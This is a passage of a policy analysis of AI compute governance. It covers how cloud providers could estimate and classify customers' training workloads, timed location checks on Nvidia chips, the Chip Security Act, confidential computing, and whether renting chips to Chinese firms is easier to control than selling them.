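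The Commission's second method, for some large language models, multiplies the number of parameters (the values a model learns) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. By this method, 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations would train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 5.9 trillion tokens. A provider using this method doesn't have to guess at utilisation, but it needs the parameter and token counts, which only the customer has.

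### What providers would do with the estimates

Heim and colleagues want large cloud providers to act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Besides securing their machines, providers would keep records, check what customers say about their computing, and cut off customers who break the rules. For the largest customers, the checks would work roughly as follows:

1. The provider lists the arrangements of chips it offers that could efficiently train a leading model. This list may be short.
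2. It collects usage data from known programs on those machines, and uses the data to develop tests that separate one kind of work from another.
3. Before renting out such a cluster, it identifies the customer and asks what the cluster is for.
4. While the customer is working, software compares the usage data with the customer's answer.
5. If the two don't match, or the software isn't sure, staff investigate.

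The provider might report to the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Low-risk customers could face occasional spot checks and riskier ones continuous monitoring.

In step 4, the provider only has to notice that a customer who promised to run a shopping website has kept 800 chips working in sync for three months. It doesn't have to work out from scratch what the subsidiary is doing. But this method only catches lies that change the usage data. If the subsidiary says it is training a language model for customer service, the provider can't disprove that from the readings, whatever the subsidiary is really training the model to do.

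More recent work has extended the idea from training models to running them. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the running of finished models, and finds that fifteen build on technology that a major provider already uses commercially. However, a tool that works well for billing or blocking spam may not be reliable enough to enforce a law.

### Telling training from other work

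Training a model and running it leave different physical traces. To run a language model, a computer does a forward pass, which takes text through the model to get an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The computer then updates the parameters. This step mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the processors have less to do and the power draw briefly dips.

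In a large training run, many chips go through this cycle together. Lockwood, in *training vs inference*, quotes a study in which training changed the power draw by up to 37.5% of the available supply within two seconds. Running trained models changed it by at most 9%, with a daily rhythm as users woke up and went to bed.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether routine readings are enough to detect AI training. They recorded nine measurements once a second that Nvidia's chips already report, including power, temperature, memory use and the traffic to and from the chip. They did this for 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The runs included training and running AI models, scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

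A program that learned from these readings distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, using 30 seconds of data at a time. When the researchers left one type of chip out of the learning data, the program was at least 99.4% accurate on that type. Collecting the readings did not noticeably slow the chips down.

The false alarm rate was 3.06%, which is low for an experiment but could be a problem for a cloud company. Suppose a provider tests 1,000 customers once each, and ten of them are training models. The classifier would probably flag all ten, along with about 30 of the others, so three out of four flags would be wrong. Repeated tests would help if the errors were random, but less if a customer's unusual program caused a false alarm every time. Errors would also be more serious if the provider reported flagged customers to a government. Heim and colleagues had the same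 concern about an earlier classifier, which reached 95% accuracy on records from a computing centre at MIT.

A provider can also measure power from outside the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings as it ran 17 openly available language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training a model, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models not in its training data. The probe took 10 million readings a second, but the results hardly changed when the researchers kept only one reading in 256.

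The probe is more useful to a government that doesn't trust the provider than to the provider, because the chip's owner can't rewrite the probe's readings in software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for signs of use in the timing of small calculations, for cases where neither the chip nor its host computer is trustworthy. But somebody has to install the probes and watch over them. The Japanese provider's 2,000 chips would need many probes, unless measuring whole servers also works.

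These results are good evidence that ordinary training is recognisable. The evidence is weaker for the large rentals that matter most, because Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips per machine, Gargiulo and Kulp used one, and neither study tested a cluster of hundreds of chips. Large runs may well be easier to recognise, since they also produce distinctive traffic between servers. Gargiulo and Kulp arranged their training so that every five-second recording contained at least one full update. A provider that recorded a slower run for only five seconds might miss the update.

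Sharing a chip makes the readings harder to interpret. A power reading covers the whole chip, so if the reseller splits an H100 among seven customers, the reading combines one customer's training with the other six customers' work. A customer that wants to mislead the provider can also change how its programs run, which usually slows them down, so accuracy measured on ordinary programs is an upper estimate of accuracy against such a customer.

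Training a model is becoming harder to distinguish from running one. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks like ordinary use, and is occasionally updated from the results. Ansari's earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), warns that the two kinds of work may become harder to separate as their designs converge. A provider would at least have to keep updating its classifier, much as an antivirus company does.

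### A large job is not necessarily a dangerous one

Even a perfect classifier of this kind would show only whether a chip is training a model. It wouldn't distinguish a translation service from a system for picking targets, because they differ in their data and intended use, which the provider has agreed not to look at.

The November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so a provider might want to know whether a customer is training a recommender or a language model. Neither of the two experiments tried to distinguish them. Rahman and Tajdari describe another system, WAVE, that distinguished families of running models with 87% to 93% accuracy. But it relied on a debugging tool that increased running time by 1,200% to 5,300%, which no customer renting a machine by the hour would accept.

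A workload's size can mislead in the other direction too, because some military work needs very little computing power. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. An intelligence agency that used a 70-billion-parameter model to read a million intercepted messages of 500 tokens each would need about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly one 35,000th of what the subsidiary could do in 90 days. A single server with eight H100s could finish in about a day, even at 10% of its top speed.

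Training thresholds would not cover that job, since it involves no training. According to Ansari, none of the EU, US and British schemes addresses running finished models. Ansari adds that developers can get more out of a trained model by letting it reason for longer, try a problem many times or use other software, and that capable models increasingly fit on consumer hardware.

The known rentals by the military-linked university in Xi'an fit this pattern. If its two contracts for H200s each covered one server, the university could have performed about 1.2 × 10²³ operations in seven months at 40% utilisation, or about 1% of the EU's systemic risk threshold. A classifier would correctly label its simulations of structures and fluid flow as "not AI" and would not flag them.

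Monitoring by size therefore has the same limits as the TPP threshold. It can identify a developer training a leading model, but a size threshold low enough to include a missile designer would also include thousands of ordinary customers, and the provider would still have to find the designer among them.

### Thresholds wear out

The same number of operations also produces a better model every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 annually. Even a threefold annual drop is a problem for a threshold written into law.

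Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ operations to train today. The subsidiary's 800 chips could train an equally capable model in a 90-day run a little over three years from now at the slow rate, or 11 months from now at the fast rate. If the threshold stayed at 10²⁶, the provider would have nothing to report.

A government can lower the threshold, but each cut brings in more customers, most of them doing ordinary work. Eventually the necessary computing might fit on small clusters that nobody monitors. *The Closing Window* describes the extreme case, in which someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer GPU and this kind of control would probably stop working. Monitoring the largest clusters makes more sense if the aim is to watch the newest and most capable models, since a developer who wants to lead will still benefit from having more chips than its rivals.

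### Adding up work at several providers

A provider with several data centres can easily combine its own records, but it can't combine them with its competitors' records. If a company rented 700 H100s from each of ten providers for 90 days, each provider would estimate about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, around a fifth of the EU's threshold, even though the total would be more than double the threshold. The company may be splitting its work only because a single provider often doesn't have enough free chips.

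Ten separate rentals can contribute to one model. In data-parallel training, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites combine their changes. This used to require constant communication over fast links, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains that newer methods need much less. The developers of the model INTELLECT-1 trained it over the internet, synchronising their machines only once every 38 minutes. A provider might notice regular bursts of data going to another company's servers, but would need that company's records to know what was happening there.

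A customer can also train a model with one provider for, say, a month, then move it half-finished to the next. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend recording the rate of computing as well as the total. A customer computing fast enough to pass the threshold within a few months would stand out, even if it left before reaching it.

They were fairly optimistic that customers would struggle to evade a threshold by splitting work among providers. In 2024 they argued that a new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so a threshold just above existing models would force an evader to find more than ten large providers. Few companies could offer that much capacity. But the argument depends on new models needing far more computing than old ones, and algorithmic progress reduces that need. The argument is also weak for a threshold as low as 10²³, which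 a customer could stay under by renting a few servers from each of several providers.

As with identity checks, providers could share their records or report totals to a government, but many customers would object to either.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies often rent chips for work they want to keep secret. A developer's rivals would like to know when it starts a big training run, how many chips it uses and how efficiently it uses them. Several of the largest cloud companies also build AI models, so a customer may be renting from a competitor.

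Supporters of monitoring reply that providers already have most of this information, and that none of the readings contain the customer's code or data. Rahman and Tajdari make this point about their nine measurements, which cover physical effects such as heat and electricity. Their method does avoid opening customers' files, but measurements without content can still reveal secrets. In the studies of neighbouring customers on shared GPUs, researchers used such measurements to infer the length of a model's answers. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover a neural network's design and parameters.

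Readings taken once a second reveal less than readings taken 10 million times a second, so a scheme should collect no more detail than it needs. It could also keep the raw readings with the provider and pass on only a conclusion, such as "large training run, about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations". This wouldn't satisfy a customer who distrusts the provider, but that customer was already taking a risk by renting the provider's machines.

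Privacy law raises a separate difficulty, because a European provider that collects personal data for billing needs a legal basis for also using it to police its customers. Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme would apply only to the few customers with enough chips to train a leading model, and that most of these customers are large companies. That is a good answer for training but less convincing for running finished models. These may serve millions of people, and checking individual requests would mean reading what those people write.

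Customers may also worry about which government gets the reports. Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services on request, and American surveillance law can compel US cloud companies to hand over data. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. A US demand for usage reports on foreign customers would probably meet similar objections.

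As a compromise, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, and that this government share some of the information with the United States. In the example, the subsidiary is a Japanese company, so the provider would report to the Japanese government. The US government would then depend on the provider to report honestly and on Japan to pass on the report.

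## Can the chips themselves report where they are and who uses them?

A government that relies on a provider's records has to trust the provider. Checks built into the chips could reduce the need for that trust. Each of Nvidia's recent AI chips contains a unique secret cryptographic key that it can use to sign messages, called attestations. A basic attestation proves which chip signed it, and engineers can extend it to show roughly where the chip is or what software it has loaded.

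A chip can't show much about the customer. It receives programs and data, while the customer's name and owners appear only in the account records of the cloud provider or a reseller.

### Timing a reply

GPS looks like the obvious way to locate a chip. But GPS signals are too easy to fake and often can't get through a data centre's walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Most proposals time a message instead:

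1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. *Quantum position verification* gives the formula:

maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal's trip out and back. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, internet signals travel at only about two-thirds of that speed, or about 200 km per millisecond.

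Suppose one of the two Japanese sites is in Osaka, and a landmark in Tokyo gets a reply after 8 milliseconds. The chip could be up to 8 × 300 ÷ 2 = 1,200 km from Tokyo if the signal travelled at the full speed of light, or 800 km at the speed of ordinary fibre. The nearest part of China is roughly 1,100 km from Tokyo, so this reply rules out China only if the signal couldn't have taken a faster route than fibre. If a second landmark in Osaka got a reply in 1 millisecond, that would rule out China even at the full speed of light, because the chip would have to be within 150 km of Osaka.

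A slow reply proves very little about where a chip is. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a paper on locating computers by internet delays, notes that these delays aren't directly proportional to distance. The reply also passes through the server's operating system and network card, and *5G CATS* (2026) explains that each step adds variation, so the landmark has to allow extra time. A chip in Osaka on a congested network could take as long to reply as a chip in Shanghai.

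A smuggler can add delay, but that only enlarges the area where the chip could be. It can't make a chip in Shanghai respond to an Osaka landmark in 1 millisecond. There are better ways to cheat. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that fast private lines could make a distant chip seem closer than it is, and that someone who took over a landmark could falsify the timings directly. *BFT-PoLoc* gives an example of the second problem, in which a landmark reports a false position for itself and so makes a device in the United States appear to be in Mexico.

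Someone could also extract a smuggled chip's secret key and put it in another device near the landmark, which would then respond in the chip's place. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. The manufacturer would measure these before selling the chip, and a server would later have the chip repeat the measurements. In small-scale tests, Tee and Happel re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but the method would need to tell millions of chips apart.

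### What exists so far

Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a rudimentary version of the timing check on Nvidia H100s. They estimate that a full system would cost under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, which is small compared with the profits of a large chip company.

Nvidia announced monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) explains that customers can use it to watch their chips across several data centres, and that it could indicate which country the chips are in. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia is developing a location check based on how long signals take to travel between a chip and Nvidia's servers, starting with Blackwell chips. However, the software is optional,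 and the data centre's operator installs it. *5G CATS* points out that the operator can therefore disable or remove it, so it is much more useful to an honest company than to an inspector.

The timing check also works only when a chip has power and a network connection, so it would not have located the chips that Megaspeed may have had in warehouses. For chips that don't respond, Avellar and Grunewald suggest sending inspectors or asking the owner to deliver a randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours.

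Signed replies would make inspections harder to fool, because a non-working replica of a server can't sign a random number. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged smuggling scheme. According to the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers in place of servers already sent to China.

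### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported the next day that the House's final version included the act and that Congress was on track to pass the bill within days.

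In June, the bill's sponsor put forward a version for the defence bill that shows how the law would work. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. Commerce could choose among:

- periodic inspections or stock counts at the approved site
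- periodic statements from an American company, or another company Commerce considers reliable, that it still has all its chips
- timed replies to a trusted landmark
- other methods that give "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

So the act could take effect without any chip reporting its location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. Rehman is right that surprise matters, but Commerce could still make the inspections unannounced.

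The June version doesn't direct Commerce to require a kill switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the chip. It also exempts chips in the United States. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the version the House committee passed would cost the government about $12 million up to 2031.

### The right place and the wrong customer

Even if all 2,000 of the Japanese provider's chips correctly reported that they were in Japan, the Chinese subsidiary would still be using 800 of them. The timed message travels only between the landmark and the chip, so it can't detect the engineers in Beijing who are sending the chip work. A correct location is therefore good evidence that a chip hasn't been smuggled, but it doesn't show whether someone is using the chip remotely.

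The June version of the act has the same limitation. It tells Commerce to study ways of detecting whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip, but the requirement that follows covers only diversion. Oracle could meet that requirement at a data centre in Malaysia by confirming that it still had every chip it was renting to ByteDance.

Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and "current end-user", but BIS has never clearly settled whether a cloud customer is the end user. Even if the customer is, Commerce would have to get the customer's name from the provider.

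Location checks can still support rules about renting, because an inspector needs to know how many chips a provider really has before testing its count of the chips that restricted customers use. Avellar and Grunewald treat location, users and uses as separate problems, and propose audits of the capacity that cloud providers give each customer.

### Sealing a customer's work

Confidential computing lets a customer process data on someone else's computer without the computer's owner being able to read it. The processor creates a trusted execution environment and encrypts its memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. On an H100 or a newer Nvidia chip, this environment can include the GPU.

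The US firm in the example could use this to simulate its product design in Japan:

1. The firm rents a sealed virtual machine with a GPU and starts its simulation software.
2. The ordinary processor and the GPU produce signed reports. These identify the hardware and include a measurement of the software that the machine loaded, which works like a fingerprint.
3. The firm checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
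4. If everything matches, the firm sends the key to its design through an encrypted connection that ends inside the sealed environment.
5. The simulation runs on the readable design, and the firm gets back encrypted results.

The provider's administrators can never read the design. This removes much of the practical risk, though the firm should still assume it needs an export licence. The seal also may not stop the indirect leaks that researchers have found between customers who share hardware.

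This technology is already on sale. Google Cloud offers sealed virtual machines with H100s, as *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes. For the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with the protection on and off, using a single server with eight chips. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology, but they reported the poor results as well as the good ones:

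| Work on B200 chips | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|
| Running a large language model on four or eight chips, well configured | About 1.5% to 3% less output |
| Running a model on one chip with unmodified software | About 35% to 39% |
| Training on eight chips with 16-bit numbers | 11% to 13% more time per step |
| Training on eight chips with 8-bit numbers | 24% more time per step |

The delay comes from encrypting data as it moves between chips, or between a chip and the rest of the server. The calculations hardly slow down. With a 13% slowdown overall, a 90-day training run would take about 102 days.

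A run on hundreds of chips could slow down much more. Large clusters normally move data straight from the network card into the GPU's memory, but the protected mode blocks this and sends the data through the ordinary processors instead. That path ran at about 10 gigabytes a second in Asad and Grunseid's tests, while AI clusters commonly give each chip a network connection of about 50 gigabytes a second. Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across several servers, but the gap suggests that, for now, the protected mode would slow a 400-chip run substantially. They expect a new hardware standard to remove the detour eventually.

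### The seal also protects the Chinese subsidiary

The seal works the same way for every customer, so if the Chinese subsidiary used it, the provider could not read the subsidiary's code, data or model, even under a court order. Nvidia also disables the detailed performance tools inside the sealed environment, because their readings might reveal protected data. The provider would still have its billing records and readings of power and network traffic.

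Providers normally promise not to look at customers' work, but the seal prevents them from looking even when they have good reason to be suspicious.

Attestation could restore some of that information. The subsidiary could agree to run only an approved program for training shopping recommenders, and let the provider check the program's measurement. The provider would then have evidence that the chips were doing exempt work, without seeing the shopping data.

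The approved program would have to be restrictive. A measurement identifies the software loaded at the start, and ordinary training software can train almost anything. If the approved program accepted any data and any model design, the signed report would correctly identify the program but give almost no information about what it was used to train.

### Certifying facts without revealing the work

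Several proposals would have the hardware certify or limit particular properties of a computation while keeping the rest secret. Many need a secure processor on or beside the AI chip. One group of designs is called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a strong version could make location checks unnecessary, because a government could rely on the chip to follow the rules wherever it was.

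**Signed usage records.** A chip could count its working hours or operations and sign the total every day, so the provider couldn't understate how much work its chips had done. But applying the November 2026 rule would also require the customer's name, which the chip would have to get from the provider. If the reseller used one account for 1,120 customers, the signed records would show only one account.

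**Limits on networking.** Chips could be designed to block fast connections to more than a fixed number of others. If the limit were 64, the subsidiary's 400 chips at one site would work as seven separate groups. This would mainly hinder large training runs, though the effect would weaken as developers learned to train models over slow connections. Network equipment could also provide some oversight without changes to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, so that inspectors can later check the operator's account of its work.

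**Renewable operating licences.** A chip could need a new digital licence every few months and stop or slow down without one. This would give a government some control over chips already installed, which approving data centres does not. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The June version of the Chip Security Act doesn't require this.

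A licence could also set conditions on use, such as serving no restricted customer above the threshold. The hardware would enforce the expiry date, but someone would still have to investigate the customers before renewing the licence.

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described one way to prove claims about a training run. During training, the chips regularly record a fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer keeps the intermediate weights, the data and the settings. An inspector later picks a few short stretches of the run, repeats them and checks whether the results match the recorded fingerprints.

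Repeating 1% of the subsidiary's 90-day run would take its 800 chips less than a day. If the inspector's program ran in a sealed environment, it could be set to report only its conclusion, such as "this model used 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations" or "the training data came from this list". But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware, so the inspector has to allow small mismatches without letting the developer use them to hide cheating. The inspector also has to know about every chip, or the developer could train a second model on chips it hadn't declared.

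Such a proof also covers only the past. A general language model trained on harmless text could go to a military user the next day.

These ideas are at very different stages:

| Method | What it can show or enforce | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip attestation | Which chip answered and what software it loaded | In products |
| Confidential computing | Nothing by itself about the customer; it keeps the provider out | In products |
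| Timed location check | That a working chip is within a certain distance | Prototype on H100s; Nvidia is developing its own |
| Chip fingerprints | Which chip answered, without a stored key | Small-scale tests |
| Proofs about training | How a declared model was trained | On paper, with small experiments |
| Signed usage records | How much work a chip has done | On paper |
| Compulsory networking limits | A maximum size for fast clusters | On paper |
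| Renewable licences for AI chips | That a chip stops or slows without renewed permission | On paper |

According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), it was an open question whether sealed environments could reliably certify what data a chip was processing, and do so with low enough overhead for large clusters. Progress since then has mostly made these environments faster, which helps customers keep their data private more than it helps governments learn about those customers.

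### Objections

The most serious security objection is to operating licences. If a government can switch off a chip, a hacker who steals the government's key might switch off thousands, and a bug could accidentally shut down a hospital's systems. This is a good reason to be cautious about remote shutdown, but it applies much less to a timed reply, which doesn't require the ability to switch a chip off.

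Existing hardware may also be too easy to tamper with. An owner could try to remove a check by reinstalling an older version of the chip's firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says the H100 seems to have some protection against this, but that it is probably too weak. The stricter proposals might therefore have to wait for new chips.

Chip companies have objected to location checks too. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia has not confirmed this. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, complains that trade associations want the technology proven worldwide before anyone has to deploy it worldwide. The complaint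 is fair, but a prototype on a few H100s is little evidence that a system would work across millions of chips. Starting with the countries where smuggling is most common would be a reasonable way to get better evidence, and the June version of the act lets Commerce vary its requirements by region.

Nearly all these methods also depend on the manufacturer. Nvidia designs the chips, controls the certificates behind their signatures and would run the landmarks in its own location system. It earns money from every chip it sells, and senators have just questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether he knowingly helped chips reach China. Independent landmarks and outside auditors would make location checks less dependent on Nvidia. The signatures are harder to make independent, because anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing keys could forge convincing certificates for chips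 that don't exist.

Foreign buyers have a different reason for distrust, since they may see an American tracking system as a way to spy on them. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Friendly countries may also have laws about sending data abroad, and the June version requires Commerce to work out how its rules would apply in those countries.

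Supporters reply that a timed message reveals little beyond a rough location, and that verified chips could go to more countries. The CAIS Action Fund argues that BIS must now choose between broad restrictions and widespread smuggling. The June version partly supports this argument, because it asks Commerce to suggest looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. A data centre in Malaysia that now needs a licence for every H100 might welcome location checks in return for faster approval. The provider in Japan, which usually needs no licence, would gain much less.

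## Is rented computing power easier to control than a chip that has been sold?

Rented computing power is easier to control in principle. The Japanese provider could cut off the Chinese subsidiary's 800 chips in an afternoon, whereas nobody outside China can switch off a chip that a company there owns. But the ability to cut off access only helps if the provider answers to a government that wants the work stopped, and if someone acts before the customer finishes.

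People who favour renting out computing power and people who want to restrict such rentals both say they are protecting American leverage over China. They disagree about whether the US should cut off access now or keep the power to do so in reserve.

### The case for renting

Egan and Heim argued in 2023 that controls on chip sales are blunt because the US can't take back an exported chip or control what its owner does with it. A company can also combine many small purchases into one large cluster. A cloud customer has computing power only while the rental lasts, and the provider knows how much each customer uses. A government can therefore limit how much customers rent and tighten that limit later.

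RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) proposed renting as a trade policy. American cloud companies would buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers, so the US would earn money from both the sale and the rental. The US could also bargain at every renewal, whereas a company that owns its chips replaces them only every three or four years. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* similarly suggested renting out chips in US data centres.

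Some supporters of chip sales reply that owning Nvidia's chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on its software. Just Security expects that advantage to fade, partly because the Chinese technology company Huawei is investing in ways to run Nvidia's software on other chips.

In the example, the subsidiary's 800 rented H100s can perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. If it owned the chips and used them equally hard for five years, it would get about 5 × 10²⁵. Ending the rental after 90 days would deny it about 95% of that computation.

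However, the subsidiary would keep any model it had finished in those 90 days and could run it on other chips, including Chinese ones. Cutting off access works well against a rival slowly building up its computing power, but does much less against a single dangerous project that takes three months.

RAND's point about renewals also looks weaker now, because the contracts Tan describes in South-East Asia last five to seven years, and owned chips are replaced more often than that. The US could still intervene mid-contract, but it would need some power over the provider.

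### Who could cut off the customer?

RAND assumed that American companies would own the data centres, and Egan and Heim also wrote mainly about American providers. But Asian companies own the chips in the largest reported rentals, which makes a big difference to what the US can do:

| Arrangement | Who can stop the work | What the US government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sold to a company in China | The owner | Refuse to allow further sales |
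| Chip rented from a foreign provider abroad | The provider or its own government | Block the provider's future chips or put it on the Entity List |
| Chip rented from an American provider abroad | The provider or the host government | Also regulate and punish the American company directly |
| Chip rented in the United States | The provider | Also inspect the site, though the November rule apparently doesn't cover the rental |

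CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* explores how to regulate cloud services through the "US persons" who help sell them. A Chinese customer could avoid such a rule by using a foreign provider without American staff.

The US can put a foreign provider under severe pressure if the host government cooperates. On 24 November 2026, it put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List over the risk that they would divert chips (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). By the next day, Malaysia's trade ministry had told the country's investment agency to warn data centres not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services.

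The Megaspeed case is less encouraging about how quickly the government can act. The listing came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and the Commerce Department's investigation had begun before that. The investigators needed evidence, and they suspected smuggling, which is harder to prove than a rental.

The November rule gives providers 90 days to get a licence for existing customers. That is short notice for a business with a five-year contract, but it is long enough to train a very large model. If ByteDance's planned 36,000 Blackwells in Malaysia were already running, they could perform about 2.8 × 10²⁶ operations in that time at 40% of their top speed, nearly three times the old American threshold for reporting a training run.

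Providers also have little reason to end a rental early and lose the revenue. Rented computing power is therefore easier to control only if a government monitors the customers and is prepared to break contracts.

### Watching the customer

Renting might also let American intelligence agencies learn what Chinese developers are doing. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the government to collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. He considers the value of this intelligence an open question.

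The US could probably gather little intelligence from the largest known rentals, because the law applies to American providers and these rentals come from foreign ones. Customers can also use confidential computing to hide their work from the provider. Restricting rentals in Japan or Malaysia would therefore deprive the US of less intelligence than restricting them in Virginia.

The November rule might even lead some customers to rent computing power in the United States. Tan warned in May that controlling only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to do this. The result would be close to what RAND and AI Frontiers recommended, though BIS gave no sign of intending it.

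### The case for denying access

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act argue that if the US wants to keep computing power from certain companies, it makes little sense to stop them from buying a chip but let them use it over a network. Mike Lawler, who sponsored the House bill, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the chip controls, according to Tan.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies are short of chips. A vice-president of Tencent's cloud business, quoted in the ARI letter, said that limited graphics cards and computing resources were its most severe problem in developing AI. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* calls these shortages the most significant threat to China's ambitions in AI. A company this short of chips can't easily replace 15,000 rented ones if it loses access to them.

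Tan doubts that individual rentals are large enough to matter, which seems too dismissive. He writes that INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells could fine-tune a leading model, but that training a new one would take orders of magnitude more chips. Yet in 90 days at 40% of their top speed, the 2,300 chips could perform about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, close to outside estimates of what it took to train GPT-4. The same number of operations would train a better model today.

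The argument for denying access is weaker when it depends on military use, because no public evidence connects the large offshore clusters to military work. If the US only wanted to stop military work, Egan and Heim's targeted limits would fit better than a general restriction. Slowing down China's whole AI industry would require restricting ordinary companies as well.

Tan also reports a tactical argument for waiting. Cutting off cloud access could quickly reduce China's AI capacity in a crisis, but the US can "pull this lever only once", because Chinese companies would then look for alternatives and wouldn't depend on American chips in the same way again.

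BIS reviews applications under the November rule case by case, so it can still loosen or tighten the restrictions. But it can no longer take Chinese companies by surprise. After seeing one government impose a 90-day deadline, a company would be unwise to rely on a foreign cluster for its most important work, even if BIS later approved the contract.

### Would China switch to its own chips?

Opponents of strict controls have long predicted that these controls would speed up the growth of China's chip industry. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued that cutting off American chips would push China to develop its own and would eventually weaken US leadership in AI.

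Events in 2026 tested part of this prediction. The US began to allow H200 sales to China and approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Beijing then restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on US technology, and about 600,000 H200s ended up in storage in Hong Kong. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so the stored chips could supply more than half as much computing power as Chinese companies rent in total, by ChinaTalk's central estimate.

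China was therefore promoting its own chips even when American ones were available, and the US probably couldn't stop this by selling or renting more. But the evidence doesn't rule out that US controls contributed, since Beijing might have been more willing to depend on Nvidia if the US hadn't spent the previous four years restricting the company's sales.

Chinese chips can't yet fill the gap. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* says that China's chipmakers don't have enough high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging (which joins memory and processors) to build large numbers of AI chips at the American pace. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) say that the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, which they call China's best chip. They also show that the supply is uncertain, since the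 Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 of its AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000.

For the next year or two, a Chinese company that loses access to a rented cluster abroad probably won't be able to replace all of that computing power through Huawei. Over a longer period, the company becomes another committed Huawei customer.

Tan warns that the cost of checking customers could also persuade some foreign data centres to switch to Chinese chips. A provider with Nvidia chips can't escape these controls by moving to another country, but one with only Chinese chips would be largely beyond their reach. Tan adds that Chinese suppliers have very few AI chips to export at present, so this is a future risk.

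SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may instead train their models in China and run them overseas, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This is plausible because running a model is easier to split among many small rentals than training one.

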